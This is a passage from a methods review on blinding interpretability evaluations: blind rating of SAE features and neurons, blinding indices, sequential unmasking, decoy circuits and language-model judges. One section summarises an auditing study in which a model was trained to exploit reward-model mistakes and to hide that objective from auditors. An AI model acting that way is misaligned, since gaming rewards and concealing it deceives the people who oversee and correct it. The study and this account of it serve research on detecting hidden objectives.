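Suppose the first rater passes 80 features, 40 neurons and four null controls, and the second passes 76, 44 and six. On average, they pass 78% of features, 42% of neurons and 10% of null controls. The pass rate for features is 36 percentage points higher than for neurons, with a 95% interval of roughly 23 to 49.

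The work might take this long:

| Task | Hours per rater |
|---|---|
| Discussing the rubric and 20 practice items | 2 |
| Rating 275 dashboards at three minutes each | 13.75 |
| Guessing the origin of 250 items at 20 seconds each | 1.4 |
| Total | about 17 |

At three minutes per dashboard, two raters would need about 34 hours between them. The three minutes is a guess, which the practice items would help to correct. The total would be about 25 hours at two minutes per dashboard and 53 hours at five.

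Most of those hours have nothing to do with hiding the labels, although the time required is a common objection to blinding. One person rating 200 items with the labels visible would already need ten hours, and replacing the labels with codes and shuffling the items would add none. The rest of the time goes to the second rater, the null controls, the repeats and the guesses. A team with only ten hours can leave out these extras and still hide the labels.

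*A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science*, which describes an assessment by the laboratory Forensic Science SA, similarly recommends simple, cheap measures that do not slow the work down. Monaghan and colleagues describe blinding as a continuum and say that even partial blinding can strengthen a result.

### How a dashboard gives an item away

Born uses the poker term "tell" for a detail that reveals which group an item belongs to. Some tells, such as index numbers, are easy to remove. Bricken and colleagues' model had only 512 neurons, so an item numbered 2,041 had to be a feature rather than a neuron. File names, page layouts and the number of decimal places can be just as revealing.

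An item's firing rate would also often be enough for a judge to distinguish a feature from a neuron. The feature table in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* shows this rate for each feature. Removing the number may not hide the rate completely, because an item active on only 12 texts will leave eight gaps on a dashboard with room for 20. The team could exclude every feature and neuron that cannot fill the dashboard, and report how many it excluded.

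The pattern of highlighting is harder to disguise. An SAE feature is inactive on most words, so its highlights stand alone, whereas a neuron may faintly colour the whole snippet. The program could hide any activity below a tenth of the item's maximum. But faint activity on unrelated words is evidence that a neuron has no single meaning, so hiding it could make neurons seem easier to interpret than they are. The team could rate a small extra sample with and without the faint activity to see how much hiding it changes the ratings.

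The order in which raters see features can also reveal their source, as it did for the attention features that Rajamanoharan and colleagues' raters judged separately. *Jumping Ahead* avoided this by having each rater judge a feature from every SAE in random order.

Raters may also remember features, especially if they helped to train the SAE or have seen its best examples in a talk. Retraining the SAE from a different random starting point helps, though some familiar features will probably reappear. Raters can also flag any item they recognise so that someone else can judge it. Trials of psychological treatments do something similar. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, found 27 recent trials that explained how they kept their assessors blind, and 11 of them replaced assessors who had learned a patient's treatment.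 Two trials recorded the interviews so that a new assessor could rate them after the team had masked anything revealing. The review describes what trial teams do but does not test which methods work best.

Finally, as in Bricken and colleagues' blinded rating, a jumble of topics can suggest to raters that they are looking at a neuron, and that clue has to be left in. For such cases, Born suggests "max blinding", in which the assessor does not know the purpose of the experiment. Raters from outside the field, like the 16 non-experts who judged features of image models, come close to this.

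### Testing whether the blind held

After the raters finish all the ratings, the team can check whether these precautions worked by asking them to guess where each item came from.

The usual summary is Bang's blinding index, which the team calculates separately for features and neurons:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"

An index of 0 means that right and wrong guesses balance, 1 means that every guess was right, and −1 means that every guess was wrong. Suppose the first rater gives these answers:

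| Actual source | "Feature" | "Neuron" | "Don't know" | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 features | 52 | 20 | 28 | (52 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.32 |
| 100 neurons | 25 | 45 | 30 | (45 − 25) ÷ 100 = 0.20 |

Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give 0.2 as a strict limit for successful blinding and 0.3 as a looser one, but describe both as ad hoc. The index for features is above both limits, though its 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.47, so the true value could be just below the strict limit.

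Two clinical trials suggest that careful standardisation can keep the index low. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) asked cardiologists to check and correct measurements of how well a heart was pumping. About half of the measurements came from an AI system and the rest from sonographers, the specialists who perform heart scans. The AI could have traced the heart in every frame, which would have revealed the source, so the team showed tracings for only one heartbeat. They also matched the proportions of hearts that the AI and the sonographers measured from one angle and from two. The cardiologists guessed the source correctly for 32% of the 3,495 scans and wrongly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculate indices of 0.07 for the AI's measurements and 0.09 for the sonographers'.

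*Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (2025) reports even smaller values, within 0.04 of zero, for senior radiologists who tried to tell whether material came from an AI or from junior colleagues. The radiologists had to guess the source before making their own diagnosis, so they could have judged the material by its presumed source, even though their guesses were hardly better than chance.

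Bang's index can be misleading when most people give the same answer. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalyse, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture and 19 of the 21 who received the sham treatment thought that theirs was real. The index for the real-acupuncture group was 1, which would normally indicate a complete failure of blinding. Raters who expect most items to be SAE features could produce the same pattern.

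*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares how often people in the two groups make the same guess. In the acupuncture trial, the difference is 100% − 90%, or about 0.10. In the feature example, dividing the "don't know" answers equally gives 66% − 40%, or 0.26, so the rater could tell the groups apart to some extent.

Petroff and colleagues would also remove the "don't know" option, because how often people choose it depends on how staff ask the question. In one heart trial, 29% of patients chose it at one site and 72% at another.

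### When a correct guess is not a leak

If features really are easier to interpret than neurons, a rater can guess correctly without any clue in the display. Suppose the first rater, who passed 80 of the 100 features and 40 of the 100 neurons, has no other clue and guesses "feature" for every item that passed and "neuron" for every item that failed. The index would be (80 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.60 for features and (60 − 40) ÷ 100 = 0.20 for neurons. The rater would seem badly unblinded even though the guesses came from the verdicts and did not influence them.

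Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a treatment clearly works. Monaghan and colleagues report that this is partly why the 2010 guidelines for reporting trials dropped the recommendation to test blinding.

The feature study can go further than most trials, because its null controls separate the effect of the display from that of the content. All the controls contain random text, but half are displayed like features and half like neurons. If raters say "feature" more often for the first kind, the display probably contains clues to which is which. With 25 controls of each kind, the test would reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more.

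The team can also check the rater's guesses among items that received the same verdict. If the rater can pick out the 40 neurons among the 120 items that passed, the guesses depend on something besides the verdict. That might be a leak or a difference in quality that a pass-or-fail verdict does not record. Asking the rater how they made their guesses could help determine which.

He et al. checked whether their main result depended on the cardiologists' guesses. On average, the cardiologists corrected the AI's measurements by about one percentage point less than the sonographers'. If they had favoured the AI because they recognised it, we would expect this difference to be largest when they guessed correctly. Instead, it was 0.4 points when they were right, 0.4 when they were wrong and 1.7 when they were unsure. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the cardiologists guessed after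 making their corrections, which may have influenced the guesses.

### When full blinding is impossible

Sometimes only the people who built the SAE can judge its features, or the method leaves an obvious mark on everything it produces. Kahan and colleagues describe how two medical trials dealt with similar problems.

TRIGGER compared two blood transfusion policies for patients with bleeding in the upper gut. Each hospital followed one policy, so all its doctors knew the treatment, and a doctor from elsewhere could not have arrived in time to assess new bleeding. The investigators instead made the outcome less subjective by requiring someone to see active bleeding during an internal examination. Doctors often diagnose further bleeding from symptoms alone, such as vomiting blood. This stricter rule may have missed a few patients who were too ill to be examined.

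Unblinded feature raters could use a stricter criterion, such as requiring the same word or its translation to be highlighted in at least 16 of 20 texts. This would leave them much less room to be generous, but it would also reject many meaningful abstract features.

TAPPS compared two treatments for fluid around the lungs, and its outcome was whether patients needed the fluid drained again. Many doctors would not have accepted a stranger making that decision for their patients. The treating doctor could decide alone when an X-ray showed that fluid filled at least a third of the space around the lung. In less obvious cases, the treating doctor needed a blinded colleague to agree, and the chief investigator, also blinded, settled disputes. Similarly, an SAE's developer could judge a feature alone when all 20 texts contain the same word, and need a blinded rater's agreement on the rest.

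### Recording a verdict before seeing the context

Another objection to blinding is that experts need context. A rater may understand a feature better after seeing how it affects the model's output or which layer it comes from. Forensic scientists have developed a compromise called *linear sequential unmasking*, in which an examiner records a judgement from the evidence alone before receiving further information.

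In linear sequential unmasking, a forensic examiner describes the fingerprint from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* (2022), the examiner must document any later change to this first analysis, and the procedure limits which changes are allowed. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter, proposed the original method for DNA evidence, and Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) developed the linear version in *Context Management Toolbox*.

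The FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, shows why the order matters. After the Madrid train bombings, FBI examiners declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from the scene was his. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) notes that the examiners had compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each one alone, and that those who checked the match knew the first examiner's conclusion. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) quotes an account that attributes the FBI laboratory's greater emphasis on a linear approach partly to the investigation of this error.

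An expanded version of the method ranks information by how objective it is, how relevant it is to the task and how strongly it pushes the examiner towards one answer. For a feature, a rater could start with the activating texts, write a description and lock in a score. The dashboard would then show the feature's effects on the output, and the rater would give a second score. A label written by a language model would come later, because a fluent label can steer the rater. The name of the method that produced the feature would come last or not be shown.

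*No Peeking* (Ballantyne and Celniker, 2024), an essay on blind peer review, offers a test for what to withhold. Information is relevant to a task if it is good evidence for answering the task's question, so the same fact can be irrelevant at one stage and relevant at the next. This test is hard to apply to the method's name. If most SAE features are interpretable and most neurons are not, the name is evidence about a borderline item, and a rater who used it might judge more items correctly. But the study is meant to test whether SAE features are more interpretable than neurons, and if raters settle borderline cases by assuming that they are, the result will partly reflect that assumption.

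Forensic scientists have also argued about whether context makes verdicts more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) describes a model by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker evidence of a match. This can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

Recording a judgement before seeing background information does not protect the final judgement from its influence. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) gave 252 death investigators autopsy photographs from four shootings and background material pointing to either suicide or homicide. One group gave a verdict from the photographs alone, then another after reading the suicide version. Across the four cases, their suicide verdicts rose from 18 to 94 and their homicide verdicts fell from 66 to 5. Those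 who read the suicide version before seeing the photographs ended with 59 suicide verdicts and 20 homicide verdicts, so looking at the physical evidence first did not make people rely less on the background material.

Not all of those changes were mistakes, because telling a suicide from a homicide often requires knowing the circumstances. But the results are a good reason to use the first locked score as the main result of a feature study and report later scores separately. Sequential unmasking would offer little protection if the second score replaced the first.

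The team also needs to know how often raters change their minds without new information. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) cites an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another study, cited by Quigley-McBride and colleagues, examiners who looked at the same prints again reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. The studies may not be directly comparable, but ordinary inconsistency could account for more than half of the 17%. In the feature study, the team would use the 25 repeated items to measure this baseline.

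These experiments support the reasoning behind sequential unmasking, but they do not measure whether laboratories that adopt it make fewer errors. The method seems workable for routine tasks. Costa Rica's forensic service has introduced it in the section that examines questioned documents, together with training and blind proficiency tests, according to the US Department of Justice. It may suit open-ended work less well, as *Decision-making at the crime scene* (2026) finds it unclear how investigators could apply the method while examining a crime scene. Rating a fixed set of dashboards is much closer to examining documents, since a program can control what the rater sees and when.

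## How can a claim about a circuit be judged blind?

A coordinator can shuffle feature dashboards because there are hundreds of them and each takes only a few minutes to judge. A circuit claim, by contrast, usually comes from one long investigation. The same researcher often chooses the behaviour to explain, runs the experiments, names the parts and decides when the explanation is complete. The researcher has therefore made most of the decisions that bias could affect before a second person has anything to judge.

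Even the list of parts in a circuit depends on the researcher's decisions. To find a circuit, researchers typically replace one part's activity with its activity on an altered prompt and measure how much the output changes. They average the results over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) varied several of these steps at once for GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of completing sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They obtained many different circuits, and no method gave consistently similar ones. A researcher who favours one explanation could therefore keep adjusting the settings until the circuit fits it, without meaning to mislead anyone.

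### How subjective the names are

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared automated analyses with expert accounts of circuits for six tasks. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received the list of parts in each circuit, ran its own experiments and described what each part did. GPT-5 then tried to match each description to one of the experts' descriptions. The agent did fairly well, but in some mismatches the expert account itself was doubtful.

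One mismatch concerned an attention head, a part that lets a language model draw on earlier tokens. The published account of a circuit in Pythia-160M called this head a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends mainly to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples from a large text collection and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them (95% interval roughly 34% to 50%).

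The published name isn't necessarily wrong. The original researchers were explaining one task, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The head might behave more consistently on those sentences than on general text, although the agent's experiments didn't find a consistent pattern either. Researchers also have no agreed threshold for using the name. One might require the previous token to come first 90% of the time, and another might accept 40%. A researcher whose circuit needs a previous-token head has a reason to accept the lower figure.

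Researchers also have to decide which parts of a circuit belong together, and Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test these groupings without human judgment. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The team measured the effect of swapping every pair of heads in five of the circuits, then calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are more like their own group than like the nearest other group. The experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, so the experts had clearly found some real similarities. But a score of 0.02 means that the heads in that circuit were, on average, about as close to another group as to their own. The test can't check the groups' names, since a well-formed group could still have the wrong label.

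### Predicting a feature from its circuit

Dunefsky and colleagues, who used blinded ratings to compare transcoder features with SAE features, also ran "blind case studies" of circuits. They worried that a researcher who has already seen the texts that activate a feature will look for a circuit that fits those texts and ignore connections that don't. So they hid the texts and tried to work out what a feature does from its circuit alone.

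Transcoders make this possible because the contribution of one feature to a later one splits into two factors:

contribution = f₁ × (d₁ · e₂)

Here f₁ is how active the earlier feature is, d₁ is the direction it adds to the model's activity, and e₂ is the direction that activates the later feature. The product d₁ · e₂ depends only on trained weights, so an investigator can calculate it without any text. The investigator can also use the weights to calculate how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate a feature. For one early feature, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it responds to Eastern European surnames.

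The team chose features at random from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and followed three rules:

- The investigator may not see the words of any prompt and must refer to prompts and tokens by number.
- The investigator may calculate which features are active on a hidden prompt and how they are connected.
- The investigator may use anything that comes from the weights alone.

For feature 355, the investigator started with token 37 of prompt 5701, where the feature was strongly active. Two early features contributing from that token responded to semicolons. A feature at token 36 responded to years such as 1973 and 1967, one at token 35 to surnames, and one at token 31 to an opening bracket. The investigator guessed that feature 355 is active on semicolons in academic citations, and a second hidden prompt gave a similar pattern. The team then looked at the texts. The first prompt contained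 "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the other top examples also fitted the guess.

Many of the examples had a comma before the year, but the circuit did not include it. When the team tested a citation with and without it, the feature was about equally active (12.5 and 12.1), so leaving out the comma was correct.

The paper gives the number of case studies as nine in one place and eight in another, but its appendix lists nine:

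| Feature | Guess from the circuit | What the texts showed | Team's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| 1447 | The single token "All" | The same | Success |
| 6569 | "Told" or "said in an interview" | The same | Success |
| 4911 | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| 6414 | Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
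| 235 | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 2725 | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | The same, but in any text | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A feature that depends on local context | Failure |
| 9030 | "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general | Failure |

For seven of the nine features, the investigator followed a stricter rule and could not see which first-layer features were active on the hidden prompt. First-layer features often respond to a single token, so a list of the active ones reveals much of the text. The investigator studied features 355 and 235 without this restriction, so the citation example is one of the easier cases.

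Even without seeing any text, an investigator can piece together a plausible explanation from scattered evidence, as happened with feature 479. Across three prompts, the circuit led to early features for "estimated", "total", "length", "annual" and "revenue", and to many others that the investigator found inconclusive. The investigator combined the ones that fitted together into "with a total estimated". Some of the strongest examples matched this guess, but many of the weaker ones were quite different. Without the final check against the texts, the explanation might have seemed as good as the one for citations.

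However, the final check was not blind, because the team judged its own guesses, and some of the verdicts could have gone the other way. "Biology" is a narrow guess for a feature that responds to sciences, and "synonyms of 'to catch'" is a broad one for a feature that responds to "caught", yet the first counts as a failure and the second as mostly a success. A strict judge might accept only the five clear successes, while a generous one might accept eight. A better check would give an outsider the nine guesses and the nine sets of texts in random order and ask them to match the two. Random matching would get one right on average.

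These case studies test whether a feature's connections contain enough information to predict what activates it, not whether the circuit explains anything the model does with the feature afterwards. A correct guess may also miss details of the original model. Feature 235 activated at 20.0 on "He was caught" but only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced the earlier layers they imitate, the figures were 16.5 and 9.0, so the transcoders had lost much of the distinction.

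### Searching for a planted objective

Another way to keep investigators blind is to plant something in a model and ask them to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind auditing game of this kind. One team at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated it without knowing the objective or how the first team had trained the model.

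The objective involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The organisers wrote fictional documents describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained the language model on the documents and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the mistakes. It also began to exploit the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The organisers also trained it to conceal this tendency.

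Investigators had to explain why the model behaved oddly and list related behaviours. To succeed, they had to attribute the behaviour to the supposed mistakes of reward models and identify more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Result | Elapsed working hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | Found the objective | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | Found the objective | 11 | 31 |
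| 3 | Model and training data, no SAEs | Found the objective | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Could only send prompts to the model | Did not find it | over 14 | over 70 |

The hours for the first three teams count the time until they discovered the fictional documents, after which the rest was easy. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

Comparing Team 1's time in the table with Team 3's six hours exaggerates the advantage of SAEs, because Team 1 was formed only after one of its members had found the documents. The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs. One member, working in New York, found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others in California had woken up. The organisers then put that person and anyone who had seen the solution in Team 1, and everyone else in Team 2. Team 1's time is therefore the fastest result from a larger group.

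Team 1 found the documents by checking which SAE features were active on a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors". Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence in a simple search by similarity of meaning, which ranked one of the fictional documents 20th. The search used a small separate model and no information from inside the model under investigation. SAEs worked in some cases where the search failed, such as when the input was an example of an odd behaviour rather than a description of it. But the researchers who ran these comparisons knew the answer, and they acknowledge that a blind investigator might not have thought of the same inputs.

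The game also contained clues that could give away the answer, like those that can unblind a rater. The organisers failed to remove revealing tags from 44 of about 70,000 training examples, and Team 2 found them. Team 3 found the documents by searching for a fictional name that happened to recur, although it was about to try more sensible keywords such as "reward model".

An auditing game tests whether a set of tools can help people find a true answer they don't already know. The organisers can check each answer against what they planted, which leaves little room for generous judging. But all three successful teams found the objective through documents that described it, and none had to show which parts of the network produced the behaviour. To test claims about circuits, organisers would have to plant a mechanism, for example by training two small models to give the same answers by different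 methods and asking investigators which method each model uses.

### Predicting the results of interventions

A correct explanation should help someone predict what will happen when the model or its input changes. A judge who predicts the result before seeing it can't reinterpret the explanation afterwards to fit. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, an automated system that produces thousands of such tests.

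CHIVE looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to ordinary prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When CHIVE renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

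The system turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the team kept only claims where the actual change was at least 50 points (true) or at most 15 (false). A language model that was not given the result wrote the description of each edit, so the wording could not reveal the result. The false claims were also plausible, because the system had selected those edits for testing.

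The judges were AI agents. Some saw only the conversation and the claim, while others could also use one of three interpretability tools that read the model's internal activity. An activation oracle answers questions about the activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in words, and an SAE lists the active features with their labels. The table gives the scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

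| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the judges, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. Changing how many times Opus could use the tools made no real difference. Karvonen and colleagues also found no improvement with a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

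The first row is the most important part of the design because it shows that the judge could do just as well by reading the conversation. Without it, a score of 0.81 from a judge using an SAE would look like strong evidence that SAE features explain the model's behaviour. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most interpretability case studies in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, lack this comparison.

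The tools did sometimes change the judges' answers. Using the natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually to "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out. The tool's descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they linked the two as cause and effect for only three of 479 true claims.

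A plausible theme could mislead the judge. In an earlier run, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt. The judge concluded that Gemma had thought of a famous streamer, because the interpretability tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. A reader of a circuit diagram could make the same mistake by treating features with a common theme as a chain of causes.

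CHIVE tested no circuits, and its interventions changed prompts rather than parts of the network. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that circuits might do better, since the causal link may be missing from the activity their tools read. The same design could test this by showing one group of judges a prompt and the model's answer, and showing another group a circuit diagram as well. Both groups would predict what happens when researchers switch off particular sets of features.

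The interventions would need careful selection. In Lindsey and colleagues' circuit that leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", researchers could replace the "Texas" features with "California" features, but many people would predict "Sacramento" without seeing a diagram. A better test would use interventions for which the proposed circuit and an obvious alternative predict different results. Even then, success would show that the diagram is useful for predicting those results, but a different circuit might predict them equally well.

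### Hiding the result until the method is fixed

Physicists face a similar problem when the team that designs an experiment also analyses the data and expects a particular value. The team may keep looking for errors until the result agrees with earlier measurements, then stop. Klein and Roodman write in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* that there is at least circumstantial evidence that experimenters' preconceptions have affected past measurements. In a blind analysis, physicists do not learn the result until the analysis is complete.

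One technique is to have a computer add a secret number to the result:

displayed result = true result + secret number

The secret number stays the same throughout, so a correction that raises the true result by 0.3 also raises the displayed result by 0.3. The physicist can see how much each correction changes the result, but not whether the change brings it closer to the expected value. Once the method is final, the computer subtracts the secret number.

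Blind analysis does not prevent people from looking at data or fixing mistakes. UBC's *Blind Analyses*, a physics talk, explains that a blind analysis can still be wrong and that the team has to commit in advance to publishing whatever result appears. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, a post about using the method in psychology, adds that it needs at least two parties, a data manager who hides the results and an analyst who designs the analysis.

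A circuit study could use a secret number to disguise some of its measurements, such as how much the model's accuracy falls when researchers remove the circuit. The researchers could then compare versions of the method without knowing whether the fall was large enough to support the claim. But most of the subjective decisions in a circuit study concern the circuit diagram, which a secret number can't disguise.

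### Decoy circuits

The data manager could mix the diagram of the real circuit with decoys. Suppose a team wants to explain ten behaviours. For each one, a program prepares the real circuit and four decoys with the same number of parts and connections. The investigator names the parts of all five, writes an explanation for each and then chooses the one that seems real. Guessing would give two correct choices out of ten on average, and five or more only about 3% of the time.

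An outside judge could also rate the explanations without knowing which circuits were real, with the decoys serving as a null control. If the judge was convinced by the explanations of eight of the ten real circuits but also by those of 24 of the 40 decoys, the investigator could evidently write a convincing explanation for most circuits, real or not.

The results would depend heavily on how the program makes the decoys. Parts drawn at random from the network would be easy to reject because they have nothing to do with the prompt. A harder decoy for the Dallas example would contain features for Texas, cities and state capitals that are active on the prompt but barely affect the answer. It would convince an investigator who judges the parts by their themes, but one who can run experiments on them and checks their effects should reject it. If the investigator sees only the diagram, the program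 would have to invent connection strengths for the decoy, and even a careful reader might be unable to detect it.

Another kind of decoy keeps the real parts but scrambles the experimental results. Haklay and colleagues did something similar with their AI agent, mixing the real results for one circuit with randomly rearranged ones and increasing the scrambled proportion in steps. The agent's accuracy fell substantially only when that proportion exceeded 70%. The fall suggests that the agent was using the evidence. Its accuracy may have stayed high until then because the real pattern was still visible through the noise, or because the agent remembered the answer. Claude could list specific heads and their published roles when the team asked it about this circuit without providing any results. An investigator who has read about a circuit isn't blind to it, so a decoy study should use behaviours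 that nobody has explained yet.

Decoys test whether an investigator's explanation depends on the circuit being real. They do not show that the explanation is correct, because someone might recognise the real circuit and still mislabel its parts. They also cannot reveal or correct for an earlier biased choice of behaviours, such as when a team tries 40 and keeps the ten with the neatest circuits.

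### Fisher's objection to hiding results

In medical studies that don't assign treatment at random, researchers often decide how to adjust for differences between treated and untreated patients before they see how the patients fared. Fisher (2020) argues in *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* that hiding outcomes in this way is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent fishing, which means choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result.

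Hiding the outcomes is not enough because an analyst may be able to predict them. Suppose older patients usually do worse and the treated patients happen to be younger. An analyst who wants the treatment to look good can decide, without seeing any outcomes, not to adjust for age, knowing that this will probably help.

Fisher compares a blinded analyst with one who sees the outcomes, assuming that both choose whichever method they expect to favour the treatment most. If the treatment has no real effect, then under certain conditions

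blinded bias ÷ unblinded bias ≥ √(share of the variation in outcomes that the analyst can predict)

If the analyst can predict 25% of the variation, the blinded bias is at least half as large as the unblinded one. This assumes that the analyst knows exactly how the visible information relates to the outcomes. In simulations where analysts had to learn this relationship from a separate dataset of at least 100 people, the blinded bias for the same 25% was about a quarter as large as the unblinded one, or more.

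The reasoning behind the formula also applies to circuits, though the formula itself does not. A researcher who has worked on GPT-2 for months knows roughly which prompts produce clean results and which layers respond strongly to interventions. Hiding the final measurements would not stop that researcher from choosing favourable prompts and layers.

The objection is weaker for researchers who are trying to be fair. Fisher notes that bias under blinding seems to require a malicious or at least self-interested analyst. He also notes that without blinding, a well-meaning analyst who sees a surprising result may start to doubt the method and change it. Blinding prevents this error, which is probably common in circuit research because there are so many settings to reconsider.

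Instead of hiding outcomes, researchers can explore one part of the data and save the rest for the final test, much as a feature study can save unopened dashboards. For estimating a treatment's effect on the people who received it, Fisher also describes a way to split the data that still uses every patient's outcome in the final estimate. Circuit researchers need this less because they can usually write more prompts. They could explore 200 prompts freely, write down the circuit, the names of its parts, the settings and a pass mark, and then run the test once on 200 new prompts. The new prompts should include different kinds of text, because otherwise a head that attends to the previous token only in one type of sentence could easily pass.

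Splitting the data prevents researchers from tailoring the method to the final test, but observer bias can still affect how the result is judged. A computer can decide whether accuracy falls by at least 30 percentage points. If a person has to decide whether new texts fit the label "past-tense synonyms of 'to catch'", that person should not know whose label it is or which answer would support the circuit.

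## Would replacing human judges with language models solve the problem?

A language model could judge each label without being told whose it is. Each rating can start in a fresh session, so nothing carries over from earlier dashboards, and the researcher controls what goes into the prompt. Models also make large studies possible. At three minutes per dashboard, a person would need 500 hours to rate 10,000 features, whereas many copies of a model can rate them in parallel.

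But starting a fresh session doesn't make a model a blind judge. Labels affect models' judgments too, sometimes more than people's, and models may have retained published findings from their training.

### A blinded evaluation with two model judges

The SAEs in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* save storage by restricting each feature's direction to d of the 512 numbers that describe the model's activity. With d = 200, the SAE learns 2.6 times fewer values than a standard one, and with d = 7 it learns 73 times fewer. To test whether the features were still interpretable, the study had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each score 75 coded dashboards three times, from 1 (unrelated texts) to 5 (a clear theme). The models also proposed a short label or answered "no clear concept".

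| SAE design | Average score | 95% interval | Features with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.59 | 3.21 to 3.96 | 100% |
| Expander, d = 200 | 3.72 | 3.34 to 4.06 | 96% |
| Expander, d = 7 | 2.83 | 2.43 to 3.27 | 84% |

The drop at d = 7 is probably real. The data do not show whether the other two designs differ, because with 25 features each, the interval for their difference runs from about −0.4 to +0.7 points.

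The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.74, so they mostly agreed on which features were clearer. This doesn't show that they were right, since two models can share a bias just as two researchers can. The judges found a concept in all 25 of the standard SAE's features, but the evaluation had no null controls or human raters, so we can't tell how many of those concepts a careful person would also see.

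The choice of judge can also change many individual verdicts. In *From Input to Output*, GPT-5.6-Sol rescored explanations that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already judged, without seeing the original scores. The two models made the same pass-or-fail decision on 87.1% of explanations of a feature's effects on the output and 80.4% of explanations of how its inputs and outputs are related.

### Labels sway models too

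Haverals and Martin gave 13 models the same literary test as their human participants. With no labels, the models chose GPT-4's passage over Queneau's 49.4% of the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% of the time with swapped labels. This gap of 34.3 percentage points is two and a half times the gap among the human participants. Replacing the labels with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a similar gap, so Queneau's fame does not explain it.

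*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a label with no famous name attached. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated sets described as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". All ten favoured the first label, which raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whichever model had made the selection.

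When Chae and colleagues removed the labels, most of the models' apparent preference for their own work disappeared after adjusting for the quality of the selections and excluding two judges that barely varied their scores. Blinding may have worked unusually well here because the selections contained no writing by the models. A model that rates explanations of features might recognise its own writing style even without labels.

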